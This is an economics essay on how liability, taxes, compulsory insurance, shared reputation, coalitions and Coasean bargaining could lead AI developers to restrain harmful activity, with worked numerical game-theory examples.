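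### Liability and Pigouvian taxes

Strict liability makes a developer pay for any harm it causes, whereas the more common rule of negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. A Pigouvian tax charges the developer for the harm its activity is expected to do. Either strict liability or a Pigouvian tax could in principle raise *s* to 1.

In the one-way example, A gets 8 with restraint and 10 without it, but going without restraint does B a harm of 5. Under strict liability, A would have to pay B for that harm, which would leave A with 5, so it would do better to choose restraint. A tax of 5 would have the same effect on A, but the government would receive the money instead of B. If restraint cost A 6 instead of 2, A would go ahead and pay, which would be the right result because preventing the harm would cost more than the harm itself. In the activity example, a tax of 6 per unit would reduce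 a developer's activity from 10 units to the joint optimum of 4.

To set the tax, the government has to estimate the harm in advance. With liability, a court can measure the harm after it occurs, which is easier when the technology is new. But liability works well only if the developer can pay, the victim can prove who caused the harm, and the court acts reasonably soon.

**Insolvency.** Liability becomes weaker as the possible harm grows beyond what a developer owns. Suppose a developer with assets of 50 runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost others 1,000. The expected harm is 10, and restraint would remove the risk at a cost of 2. But the victims could collect no more than 50, so the developer's expected payment is only 0.5 and it goes ahead. Its *s* is 0.05, but would have been 1 if the disaster had cost 50. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

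A tax of 10 charged in advance would avoid this problem, because the developer would rather spend 2 on restraint than pay the tax. But the government would have to know that the risk was 1%, and it could only guess the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

**Causation.** Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, or which one. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI could trace the attacks through its own records, but someone who finds a fake intimate image of herself online may be unable to tell whose model made it. If victims can prove their case only one time in four, *s* is 0.25. A court could make up for this by awarding four times the harm whenever a victim wins, but a larger award is more likely to exceed what the developer owns.

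Lotz describes a California law that stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The victim still has to show whose AI caused the harm.

**Slow courts.** If a company can earn 15% a year on its money, damages of 5 paid in five years are worth about 2.5 today, unless the court adds interest. That is still more than the 2 that restraint costs, but restraint no longer pays if the victim has less than an 80% chance of winning. Many victims, like Hugging Face, won't sue at all.

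The effect of a new liability also depends on what it covers. Tsoy finds that if a law moved half of the travel agencies' existing liability to their supplier, the supplier would raise its fees to match and nobody would invest more in safety. Making the supplier pay for harm that nobody pays for now would increase investment if safety training could prevent most of that harm. Otherwise, the new liability might mainly reduce the profits that fund safety.

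Victims can sometimes prevent harm more cheaply than developers can, which is an argument against putting the whole cost on developers. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon told the inquiry that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites. Victims who expected full compensation would have less reason to spend that money. But many thousands of organisations would have to protect themselves against the agents of a few companies, so it is probably cheaper for the companies to control their agents.

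### Rules that apply before the harm

A regulator can require a minimum level of safety and penalise a developer that falls short, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total investment in safety, and a high enough standard increases it. A very strict standard may lower profits so much that the supplier leaves the market. This result assumes perfect enforcement, which is hard to achieve when much of what developers do is hidden from regulators.

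A duty to report incidents would deal with part of that problem. Australia is considering one, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a duty. The penalty for concealment would have to be large. Suppose a developer that admits a breach loses 3 units through inquiries and lost business, and a concealed breach has a one in ten chance of being discovered. The extra penalty for concealment must then be more than 27 units, or the developer can expect to lose less by concealing the breach.

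### The case for and against compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance can help with insolvency by replacing a loss that the developer could never pay with a premium that it has to pay this year. If the law required the developer with assets of 50 to insure against the whole loss of 1,000, an insurer that understood the 1% risk of disaster would charge at least 10. Restraint would cost the developer 2 and save it that premium.

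Insurance encourages restraint only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, a developer saves nothing through restraint and has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. This is "moral hazard", the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects evidence for and against regulation by insurance. Some insurers have inspected their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win business, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance does the least good for small risks and for accidents that harm a company's own customers, because the market already punishes those. It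 could do the most good for catastrophes that harm outsiders, which the market does little to punish.

Trout therefore proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a specialised "mutual", an insurer that its customers own. An insurer owned by a single developer would not meet the requirement. A mutual would also give developers a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Trout considers the objections that nobody can price such risks, that insurers would gain political influence and that insurance might displace direct regulation. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

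Insurance premiums currently do little to restrain AI developers or the firms that use their models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most insurance of AI agents is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies cover them without mentioning or pricing the risk. A firm therefore gets no discount for controlling its agents well. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies, which puts the cost back on the firm but leaves victims with nobody to pay them if the firm fails.

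The market is also concentrated, with three companies' models used in more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on claims being spread out over time. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers work together. They point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. For the largest risks, they suggest a mutual insurer for the developers of the most capable models, along with government support. But that support would bring back moral hazard if developers came to expect taxpayers to pay for a disaster.

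Requiring developers to carry insurance seems most justified for large losses that an insurer can estimate from tests and inspections, and least justified for unprecedented catastrophes, where the premium would be little better than a guess.

### A reputation that rivals share

Part of the harm from an accident falls on developers that had nothing to do with it. Trout gives the example of an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation. The public may not distinguish one AI company from another, and any law that follows an accident is likely to bind the careful companies too.

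There were signs of this in 2026. The FTC sent its demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", which is an opinion about the industry rather than one company. The poll doesn't show how many of them thought so because of the incidents.

A developer in trouble has reason to encourage this view. OpenAI told California that every major lab had the same problem, which may well have been true but also spread the blame. A rival would rather be judged separately. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents of its own involving Australian government websites. If customers and regulators believe such statements and can check them, business moves to the more careful company, and the careless one bears more of the cost. Otherwise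 developers share a single reputation, which each can damage at the others' expense.

Suppose each of five developers can save 2 by abandoning restraint, but each one that does so sets off a backlash that costs the industry 8, split evenly among the five. A developer that abandons restraint saves 2 and loses 1.6, so it goes ahead, while its four rivals lose 6.4 between them. If all five do this, each loses 8 to save 2. Because of the backlash, developers that harm the public also harm one another, and all five would be better off with an agreement to hold back.

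## When is a coalition of developers that harm each other stable?

Developers that harm one another would all gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would gain more if the others held back and it did not.

Economists have studied this problem mainly through environmental treaties. No court can force a country to keep a treaty the way it can make a company keep a contract. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each country keeps it out of its own interest. In the usual model, each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

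A coalition has *internal stability* if no member gains by leaving and *external stability* if no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both tests to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels by d'Aspremont and co-authors. A company outside a cartel benefits from the high price without limiting its own sales, much as a developer outside a safety coalition benefits from its rivals' restraint.

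### Working out the stable size

Take the mutual-harm model again, with *n* developers, of which *k* have joined a coalition. If the members hold back, each pays *c* and avoids a harm of *d* from each of the other *k* − 1 members. Restraint is worthwhile for them if

(*k* − 1)*d* ≥ *c*.

Suppose there are ten developers, with *V* = 10, *c* = 2.5 and *d* = 1. In a coalition of three, each member would give up 2.5 by holding back and avoid a harm of only 2, so the members don't hold back. In a coalition of four, each would avoid a harm of 3, so they do.

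| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total gain over no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer (no restraint) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5 | 26 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 9 | 52 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 10 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 65 |

Each member of a five-developer coalition has a payoff of 2.5. If one leaves, the other four still find restraint worthwhile and continue it, and the leaver's payoff rises to 5. The leaver regains the 2.5 it gave up through restraint and loses nothing, because the harm it now does falls on others. The same is true in any coalition of more than four, so no coalition of that size is stable.

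If a member leaves a coalition of four, the remaining three no longer find restraint worthwhile, so they give it up and everyone, including the one that left, goes back to 1. Each member therefore stays and gets 1.5. No outsider wants to join, since it would go from 5 to 2.5. Four is therefore the stable size. In general, the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above 1 + *c*/*d*.

The four members produce a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65. Most of it goes to the six outsiders, who gain 4 each, while the members gain 0.5 each.

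This makes it hard to see how the coalition would form. There are 210 ways to choose four developers from ten, and every developer would prefer a group that leaves it out. A coalition of two that does nothing also passes both tests, because a third developer joining would change nothing. We can use the model to work out which agreement would last if developers made it, but not whether they would make it.

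The calculation changes slightly if restraint also protects the developer that practises it, as it protects a fisher. Each member then avoids *kd* instead of (*k* − 1)*d*, and the stable size is the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*d*, provided that *c* is greater than *d*. With the same numbers, that is three. In the last section's example of five developers with a shared reputation, each developer's restraint cost it 2 and saved every developer, including itself, 1.6, so only two would keep to an agreement.

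When each developer harms only others, a coalition needs one more member to make restraint worthwhile than when each developer also harms itself, and the stable coalition is usually one member larger.

### How much the number of developers matters

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups act together more easily than large ones. He also described a "privileged group", in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if the others contribute nothing. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest that powerful states might be such a group for AI safety, setting standards for their own benefit that also protect everyone else.

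A state can benefit from its own safety standards because they protect its citizens, but a developer whose harm falls only on others lacks this reason to act alone.

With four or more developers, the stable coalition in this model always has four members, so it achieves a smaller share of the possible gain as the number of developers grows. It would achieve 80% with five developers and 8% with 50. Having few leading AI developers therefore helps, even if it makes them no more willing to cooperate. But if there were only three, none of them would want an agreement, because each would have to give up 2.5 to avoid a harm of at most 2.

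### Why agreements achieve least where most is at stake

The stable coalition can shrink when developers do each other more harm. If *d* doubles to 2, the stable size falls from four to three. The total gain rises to 46.5, but the possible gain rises to 155.

| Harm *d* | Stable size | Total gain | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 17.4 | 29 | 60% |
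| 1 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 2 | 3 | 46.5 | 155 | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 85 | 425 | 20% |

The coalition shrinks because the members' only threat is to stop holding back, and that threat becomes less believable as the harm grows. When *d* is 2, three developers would rather keep holding back than stop, so a fourth can leave and still be protected by their restraint. When *d* is 0.3, restraint is worthwhile only if all ten take part, so no one can leave without ending it, but the agreement then benefits them little.

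Reducing what developers give up by restraining themselves has the same effect. If *c* fell from 2.5 to 1 while *d* stayed at 1, the stable coalition would shrink from four developers to two.

The economist Scott Barrett made this problem well known. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) used two models of treaties and found in both that a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* likewise found that stable coalitions exist but that few countries join them. Barrett's later *International Cooperation and the International Commons* explained that cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest, because stopping free riding there takes stiff penalties, which usually hurt the countries that impose them.

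The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has published a worked example of Barrett's in which countries choose how much pollution to cut, not just whether to cut it. Ten identical countries each earn 10*Q* − *q*²/8, where *q* is the country's own cut and *Q* is the total. Without a treaty, each cuts 40 units and earns 3,800. If four sign a treaty, each of them cuts 160 units and earns 5,600. If one of them leaves, it goes back to cutting 40 units, and the remaining three reduce their cuts to 120 each. The country that left loses 2,400 because the total cut is smaller, but it saves 3,000 in costs, so it is better off leaving.

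Three countries will stay together, and they raise the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain. The stable coalition in this example would still have three members if there were a hundred countries.

These results depend on the assumptions about costs and benefits. The FAO lists versions of the model in which the number of signatories ranges from none to every country. But when there are many countries, large coalitions form only if cooperation would add very little to what the countries would have done anyway.

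A large coalition can also achieve little because outsiders take advantage of it. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli, 2021) describes eight people who share a resource. If a coalition can announce its use before the others choose theirs, a coalition of five is stable. Without a coalition, the eight would use 89% of the resource, although 50% would be best for them as a group. With the coalition of five, they use 87.5%, because the three outsiders take most of what the five leave. The coalition therefore achieves only 7% of the possible gain.

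Similarly, if careful AI developers delayed their products, their customers could move to careless developers, whose systems would then do more harm. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, call this kind of effect "leakage" and note that it further strengthens the incentive to free ride.

A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is working. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and the FAO asks whether those conventions produced full cooperation or only recorded what countries would have done anyway. Barrett points out that countries can still free ride in a treaty that everyone has joined, because the members may have secured full participation by requiring too little of each country. He nonetheless thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty can be better than a "narrow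 but deep" one when wide participation makes the work cheaper, as it does for cutting greenhouse gases.

### Free restraint and costly exits

When *c* is 0, the formula does not apply and every combination of choices is an equilibrium. A developer that leaves then saves nothing, so a coalition of any size passes both tests.

A very small cost changes this. With *c* at 0.01 and *d* at 1, a member of any coalition larger than two gains 0.01 by leaving, and the stable size is two. Real developers seem unlikely to abandon an agreement for so little. Even a slight dislike of breaking a promise would keep them in if it outweighed the 0.01.

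The same reasoning applies when *c* is large. If leaving cost a developer 2.5 or more in lost reputation, it would stay in a coalition of ten even though restraint cost it 2.5. Grabisch and colleagues study such an exit cost in an example with four countries, only three of which suffer from pollution. The coalition always ends up with two members when there is no exit cost, but a coalition of all four is stable when the exit cost is at least 1.424 (payoffs range from about 3 to 13).

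But an exit cost that keeps members in doesn't give outsiders a reason to join. In the same example, countries join or leave one at a time, with probabilities that depend on how much they gain. Even with the exit cost, the coalition stops at two members 81% of the time. It reaches four only when the country that doesn't suffer from pollution starts it, because that country will never join a coalition that already exists.

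For AI developers, this means a public promise may hold a coalition together without helping it grow. A developer that expects to lose its reputation if it leaves later might even prefer not to sign.

### What the others do when a member leaves

The coalitions above are small largely because of the assumption that, after a member leaves, the remaining members do whatever is then best for them. Other researchers assume a harsher response and reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, calls the two views the "small stable coalitions" thesis and the "grand stable coalition" thesis.

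The hopeful view relies on the *core*, an idea from the branch of game theory that allows binding agreements. An outcome is in the core if no group of players could do better by breaking away together. When players affect one another, what a breakaway group can get depends on how the others respond, so applying the core requires an assumption about their response.

A common assumption is that when any member leaves a coalition, it dissolves and each remaining member acts alone. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1983 paper by Hart and Kurz. Chander and Tulkens used the assumption in the 1990s to argue that a treaty including every country could hold.

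With our ten developers, each member of the full coalition gets 7.5. A developer that left would get 10 if the other nine kept up restraint, but only 1 if they all gave it up. Nine developers that left together and kept up restraint among themselves would each get 6.5, and smaller groups would get less. So if the remaining developers give up restraint whenever anyone leaves, no developer or group gains by leaving, and full cooperation is in the core. Bonifacio and colleagues show that the core can be empty with some other patterns of preferences, because some group always wants to break away.

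The weakness of this argument is that the nine developers would have to make themselves worse off to punish the leaver. Each would get 6.5 by carrying on without it and 1 by giving up. Barrett criticises Chander and Tulkens for relying on punishments that countries would not carry out. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) raise a similar problem for computer programs that act on people's behalf. They note that one version of the core counts a departure as worthwhile only if it benefits those who leave whatever the others do, including things the others would have no good reason to do. They then define a version that considers only believable responses.

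A developer thinking of leaving may also expect some of the others to follow it out, an assumption that falls between expecting them all to carry on and expecting them all to give up. Grabisch and colleagues attribute this assumption to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis. Suppose developers look ahead in this way and care only about where the process ends. If one developer left a coalition of eight, the remaining seven would not be stable, and others would go on leaving until only four members were left. The first to leave would then have 5, less than the 5.5 it had as a member, so it stays. Coalitions of four and eight are both stable under this assumption, and the coalition of eight achieves 52 of the possible 65. A coalition of nine or ten would still lose members, because those leaving could expect it to settle at eight.

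The right assumption for AI developers depends on the kind of restraint they have agreed to and on who leaves. Suppose they have agreed to keep criminals from misusing their models. If one company drops its safeguards, the others have little reason to drop theirs, because they would still be protecting one another and their own costs would hardly have changed. A company that left could expect the others to keep their safeguards, so the coalition would probably be small.

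An agreement to delay new models is different, because a developer that holds back loses more when its rivals press ahead. Suppose that each member loses 2.5 if every developer holds back, plus 1 for each rival that does not. Each member of a coalition of seven then loses 5.5 to avoid a harm of 6, while each member of a coalition of six would lose 6.5 to avoid a harm of 5. The stable size therefore rises from four to seven. If each unrestrained rival added 6 to the loss, even nine members would give up when the tenth left, so only a coalition of all ten would be stable.

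Competition makes it harder for a few careful developers to hold back on their own, but it also makes it believable that a wide agreement would collapse if a member left, which gives each member a reason to stay. This applies mainly to the leading developers, because the others might well abandon a delay if the strongest developer broke it, but probably not if the tenth strongest did.

A developer might still leave the coalition if it could gain a lead before the others responded. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements between states in which one side's departure restarts a race to build advanced AI. Its main test of stability is how much the first state to leave improves its chance of winning. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, because leaving then puts more at risk. Stability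 also depends heavily on how quickly others notice and respond, especially when developers deal with each other repeatedly.

### Minimum participation

Developers can try to write the harsher response into the agreement. One way is a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement binds nobody until a certain number of developers have signed it.

If the minimum is ten and the other nine have signed, the last developer gets 7.5 by signing and 1 by refusing. If fewer than nine others have signed, signing doesn't change its payoff because the agreement still isn't in force. So signing is never worse than refusing. With a minimum of four, a developer that expects four others to sign would rather stay out, so in theory the higher minimum works better.

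*Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes the effect of such conditions more generally. If each country prefers to do its part as long as most others do theirs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem, in which the countries mainly need confidence in one another.

If nine developers have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can keep the clause and get 1 each, or lower the minimum to nine and get 6.5 each. The tenth would get 10 if they lowered it, so it has an incentive to wait. The clause has the same problem as the core, since both require developers to give up something valuable to punish one that stays out.

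By signing a contract, developers could commit themselves more firmly than countries can. The FAO notes that courts will enforce contracts between firms, although many countries forbid firms to form cartels. A competition authority might see a contract to delay products as an agreement to restrict supply. If the contract were lawful, a penalty of more than 2.5 would stop members from leaving, and the minimum would give them a reason to sign. The nine would still be tempted to write a new contract without the tenth.

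A promise to hold back if others do is worth much less when it isn't binding. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* studies countries that promise to match part of one another's pollution cuts. If they can all break those promises freely, the promises become "cheap talk" and the countries do only what they would have done anyway.

A developer could also stay in the coalition and secretly break its rules. Barrett argues that this is easier to prevent than leaving. The worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider, so a response strong enough to stop members leaving would also stop them cheating. But he was writing about countries, whose conduct others could usually see. A developer that leaves has to tell the others, while one that cheats in training may go unnoticed for months, so cheating could be the harder problem for AI.

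### Unequal developers

Real developers differ in size, in how much they lose by restraining themselves and in how much one another's systems harm them. These differences can help a coalition form by making it clearer who has the most reason to join, but they can also make the coalition smaller.

Suppose that three of the ten developers run online services that other companies' agents often disrupt. Each of these three suffers 1.5 from every unrestrained rival, while the other seven suffer 1 as before. If the three hold back together, each avoids a harm of 3 and gives up 2.5. They will therefore keep holding back even if no one else does, so the seven can stay out without causing the coalition to collapse. The total gain is 22.5, compared with 32 if four of the less exposed developers had formed the coalition instead.

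The most exposed developers each gain only 0.5 from the coalition of three, but would have gained 6 from a coalition of four others. Such a developer may benefit from hiding how much it needs an agreement, or at least from waiting to see whether others will make one.

Differences can also produce large coalitions that do little. Grabisch and colleagues cite Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), who found that large stable coalitions form only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little, so the treaty has more members but hardly lowers emissions. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be companies that sign a statement and then make only token changes.

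A developer that suffers no harm from its rivals has no reason to join the coalition, so the others would have to pay it or influence it some other way. In the journal version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) conclude that payments among countries can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment.

### When the least careful developer sets the harm

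The analysis so far assumes that each developer that holds back reduces the harm a little. This is reasonable for break-ins by AI agents, since fewer careless developers probably means fewer break-ins, but less reasonable for publishing a dangerous model's weights. Once one developer has published a model that helps criminals attack computer systems, it makes little difference whether nine others have kept similar models private. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem, because the result depends on whoever does least.

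Suppose each developer suffers a harm of 9 if at least one other developer is unrestrained, and no harm otherwise. With ten developers and no agreement, each gets 1, as before. If all ten hold back, each gets 7.5. But if only nine hold back, the outsider gets 10, while each of the nine gives up 2.5 and still suffers the harm, which leaves it with −1.5.

| Developers holding back | Payoff to each of them: harms add up | Payoff to each of them: weakest link |
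|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

A coalition is worth joining only if all ten developers join, so a single outsider can prevent cooperation. This also makes the full coalition stable. If one member left, the other nine would do best to stop cooperating, so they wouldn't have to harm themselves to punish it. The leaver would get 1 instead of 7.5, so no member has a reason to leave. A minimum of ten signatories would also be credible, because nine would not want to go ahead without the tenth.

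Cooperation may fail because one developer does not care enough about the harm. If the tenth developer would suffer a harm of only 2, it will not give up 2.5 to avoid it, and the other nine each lose 6.5 because it refuses. In the earlier model, the nine could have cooperated without it and lost only 1 each.

The coalition also becomes less stable as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, 10 developers will all agree about 60% of the time, and 30 developers only about 21% of the time. An agreement among today's leading companies could therefore fail once smaller companies can build equally dangerous models.

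The developer that refuses would lose 0.5 by joining, while the other nine would gain a total of 58.5, so they could easily pay it to join.

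## What can be agreed when the harm runs only one way?

A developer that its rivals cannot harm gains nothing from their restraint, so they have to offer it something else.

Suppose developer A's software agents disrupt an online service that developer B runs, while nothing B does affects A. Restraint would cost A 3 and spare B a harm of 5. If B pays A 4 to hold back, each is better off by 1, and any payment between 3 and 5 would benefit both.

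B would be unwise to pay everything at once, because A could take the money and continue the disruption. B could instead pay in monthly instalments and stop if the disruption resumed, or sign a contract that a court would enforce.

### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that bargains like this can lead to the right result whoever the law requires to pay. He saw the problem as reciprocal, since protecting B harms A, and argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms. Most economists before him had followed Pigou in asking how to restrain the firm that does the harm.

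In Coase's best-known example, cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, and keeping it means forgoing that money. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. The law affects how much money each man ends up with but not the number of cattle.

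The same is true of A and B. Strict liability makes A hold back whenever restraint costs less than the harm of 5. Without liability, B's payments have the same effect, because B will offer up to 5.

Economists now call this the Coase theorem. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) lists five conditions for it: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, no transaction costs (the costs of making and policing a deal), values that everyone knows, and rational parties.

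Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. A hospital can't bargain with the developer whose agents will break into its computers next year, because neither of them knows it will happen. Where bargaining costs too much, Coase suggested that the government might regulate the two activities, or that one firm might own both. If A bought B, A would spend 3 to avoid a harm of 5 to its own business.

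Two people who can talk freely often reach a deal. In one version of Bar-Gill and Engel's experiment, one player held a token that she could exchange for money. The other player could take the token, which was worth nothing to him, but he could first name a price for leaving it alone. They made a deal about 75% of the time. When he instead owned the token and offered to sell it to her, they made a deal roughly as often, and he asked for about as much. Calling the taking "stealing" made no clear difference.

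The experiment suggests that people will pay someone not to harm them even when they feel they shouldn't have to. But a quarter of the deals failed under nearly ideal conditions.

### How the bargaining can fail

B may not know what restraint costs A. Suppose the harm to B is 5, and B thinks A's cost is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. An offer of 3 would always succeed and leave B with a gain of 2. An offer of 0.5 would succeed only half the time, but B would gain 4.5 when it did, for an average gain of 2.25. B therefore offers 0.5. If the true cost is 3, A refuses, and B suffers a harm of 5 that A could have prevented for 3.

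In a survey of sixty years of work on the Coase theorem, Medema (2020) concludes that the theorem fails under private information of this kind. He cites McKelvey and Page's finding that bargaining under private information favours whoever holds the legal right, so if a polluter has the right to pollute, there will be too much pollution.

Sometimes nobody knows who holds the right. Suppose B believes a court is 80% likely to order A to stop. B then expects to suffer a harm of only 1, so it will pay no more than 1 for a settlement. A thinks the chance is only 20%, so it expects to lose 0.6 in court. Agreeing to restraint now would cost A a further 2.4, which is more than B will pay, so they can't agree on a price. If both had put the chance at 50%, B would have paid up to 2.5 and A would have accepted anything over 1.5. In this example, uncertainty prevents a settlement only when the two sides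 disagree about the odds, as they easily might when courts have decided few cases about AI agents.

The number of victims also matters. Suppose the harm of 5 falls equally on B and another company, C, so that each loses 2.5. Neither will pay 3 on its own. Both would be better off by 1 if they paid 1.5 each, but each would rather pay 0.6 and leave the other to pay 2.4. If both wait for the other to offer the larger share, A gets no payment and goes ahead.

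When there are more victims, some of them can leave the whole payment to others. Suppose ten companies each lose 0.5. Seven of them could raise the 3 and gain about 0.07 each, while the other three would gain 0.5 each without paying, so every company would rather be one of the three.

Dixit and Olson, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that people first decide whether to take part in a voluntary agreement, and then those who take part bargain with one another. In this example, exactly seven companies might take part, because six would gain nothing by paying. But if each also had to pay a lawyer 0.1, that cost would exceed its gain of 0.07, and none would take part. The ten companies would go on losing 5 in total, although 3.7 would have paid for A's restraint and seven lawyers. Dixit and Olson likewise find that very small transaction costs can prevent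 an efficient agreement.

If A protected only the victims who paid, they could not leave the payment to others. This is possible for some harms. For example, a developer could tell its agents to stay away from the websites of companies that pay. But a company that received such an offer might reasonably call it a protection racket.

Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay him to reduce it again. He thought this would change the payment but not the final number of cattle. Medema quotes an early critic, Wellisz, who joked that the theory "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who can annoy other people enough.

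An AI developer might spend 1 on agents it has no other use for, then ask B for 4 not to release them. If B pays, the developer makes a profit of 3, but the 1 it spent has produced nothing of value. Defenders of the theorem reply that extortion is inefficient only if it uses up resources, as it does here. One of them, Demsetz, added that competition between extortioners would drive their price down to zero. This seems wrong for AI, because if ten developers can each disrupt B's service, paying one gives B no protection from the other nine.

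Payments may also attract new claimants. Suppose another company, D, could earn 3 from disruptive agents like A's but would have to spend 3.5 to build them. D has no reason to build them until it learns that B paid A 4. It then builds the agents, collects 4 from B and makes a profit of 0.5. B has now paid 8, but would have lost only 5 if it had never paid anyone.

The standard defence is that the theorem applies only when the list of possible claimants is closed. That list would be hard to close for AI, since more companies can build a given capability as it becomes cheaper. Liability doesn't have this problem, because having to pay damages gives companies no reason to enter the business.

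### When the harm runs in a ring

Two developers can sometimes reach an agreement without payments by bringing in a third. Suppose A's agents overload B's service, B's image generator fills C's search engine with fake images, and C's coding assistant puts security flaws into software that A relies on. Each developer harms the next by 5 and could prevent that harm at a cost of 3. Each starts with 10.

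| Who holds back | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| All three | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If A and B both hold back, A loses 3, because B never harmed it and C still does. The other two pairs have the same problem, so no pair can trade restraint for restraint. But if all three hold back, each gains 2.

No developer in the ring gains by leaving this agreement. B's restraint protects only C, so if C leaves, B has no reason to continue. B stops and saves 3, and C's payoff falls from 7 to 5. Because stopping is best for B, this punishment is easier to believe than the one in the earlier coalition of ten, where the nine remaining developers would have had to harm themselves to punish one that left.

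A pair can't gain by leaving together either. A and B could make a separate deal in which B paid A to hold back, but they would have 12 between them instead of the 14 they have in the full agreement.

Other three-way bargains are less stable. Suppose three companies can earn 12 together, while any two of them can earn 9 without the third. However they divide the 12, some pair gets 8 or less and could get 9 on its own, so the companies may never settle on a division. Aivazian and Callen used a case like this to argue against the Coase theorem. Medema thinks their objection applies less widely than it seems, because it depends on two polluters being able to save money by merging. He also reports a calculation in which the theorem holds five times out of six if all payoffs are equally likely.

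The organisers of an agreement should therefore work out who harms whom before deciding whom to invite. If B complains about A in the ring, talks between those two alone would fail unless B offered money, because C is the only one whose restraint A wants. The organisers would have to invite C as well. If no chain of harm leads back to A, somebody has to pay A or offer it something unrelated to the harm.

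### Linking restraint to other benefits

Offering something unrelated in return is called issue linkage. Head-end farmers in Nepal left water for tail-end farmers, who helped them repair the dams. Similarly, B might offer A research that is worth 4 to A, and B would lose 1 by sharing it. A would gain 1 after subtracting its loss from restraint, and B would gain 4. Their combined gain would be 5, compared with 2 from a cash payment, because the research is worth more to A than B loses by sharing it.

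Computing power or access to customers could serve the same purpose. In each case, B must be willing to withhold the benefit if A refuses. Suppose B could sell A the research for 2 and make a profit of 1. A might then doubt that B would give up the sale, and wait for B to offer the research without conditions.

A group of developers can form a *club*, which shares benefits only among its members. Suppose each member's research is worth 0.5 to every other member, and restraint still lowers a member's payoff by 3. Membership isn't worthwhile in a club of five, where each member receives research worth only 2, but in a club of eight each receives 3.5 and would lose by leaving. A club becomes more attractive to outsiders as it grows, whereas in the earlier coalitions an outsider did better as more of the others joined.

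An agreement is hard to start because nobody wants to be one of the first few members. A minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only once eight members have joined, would help.

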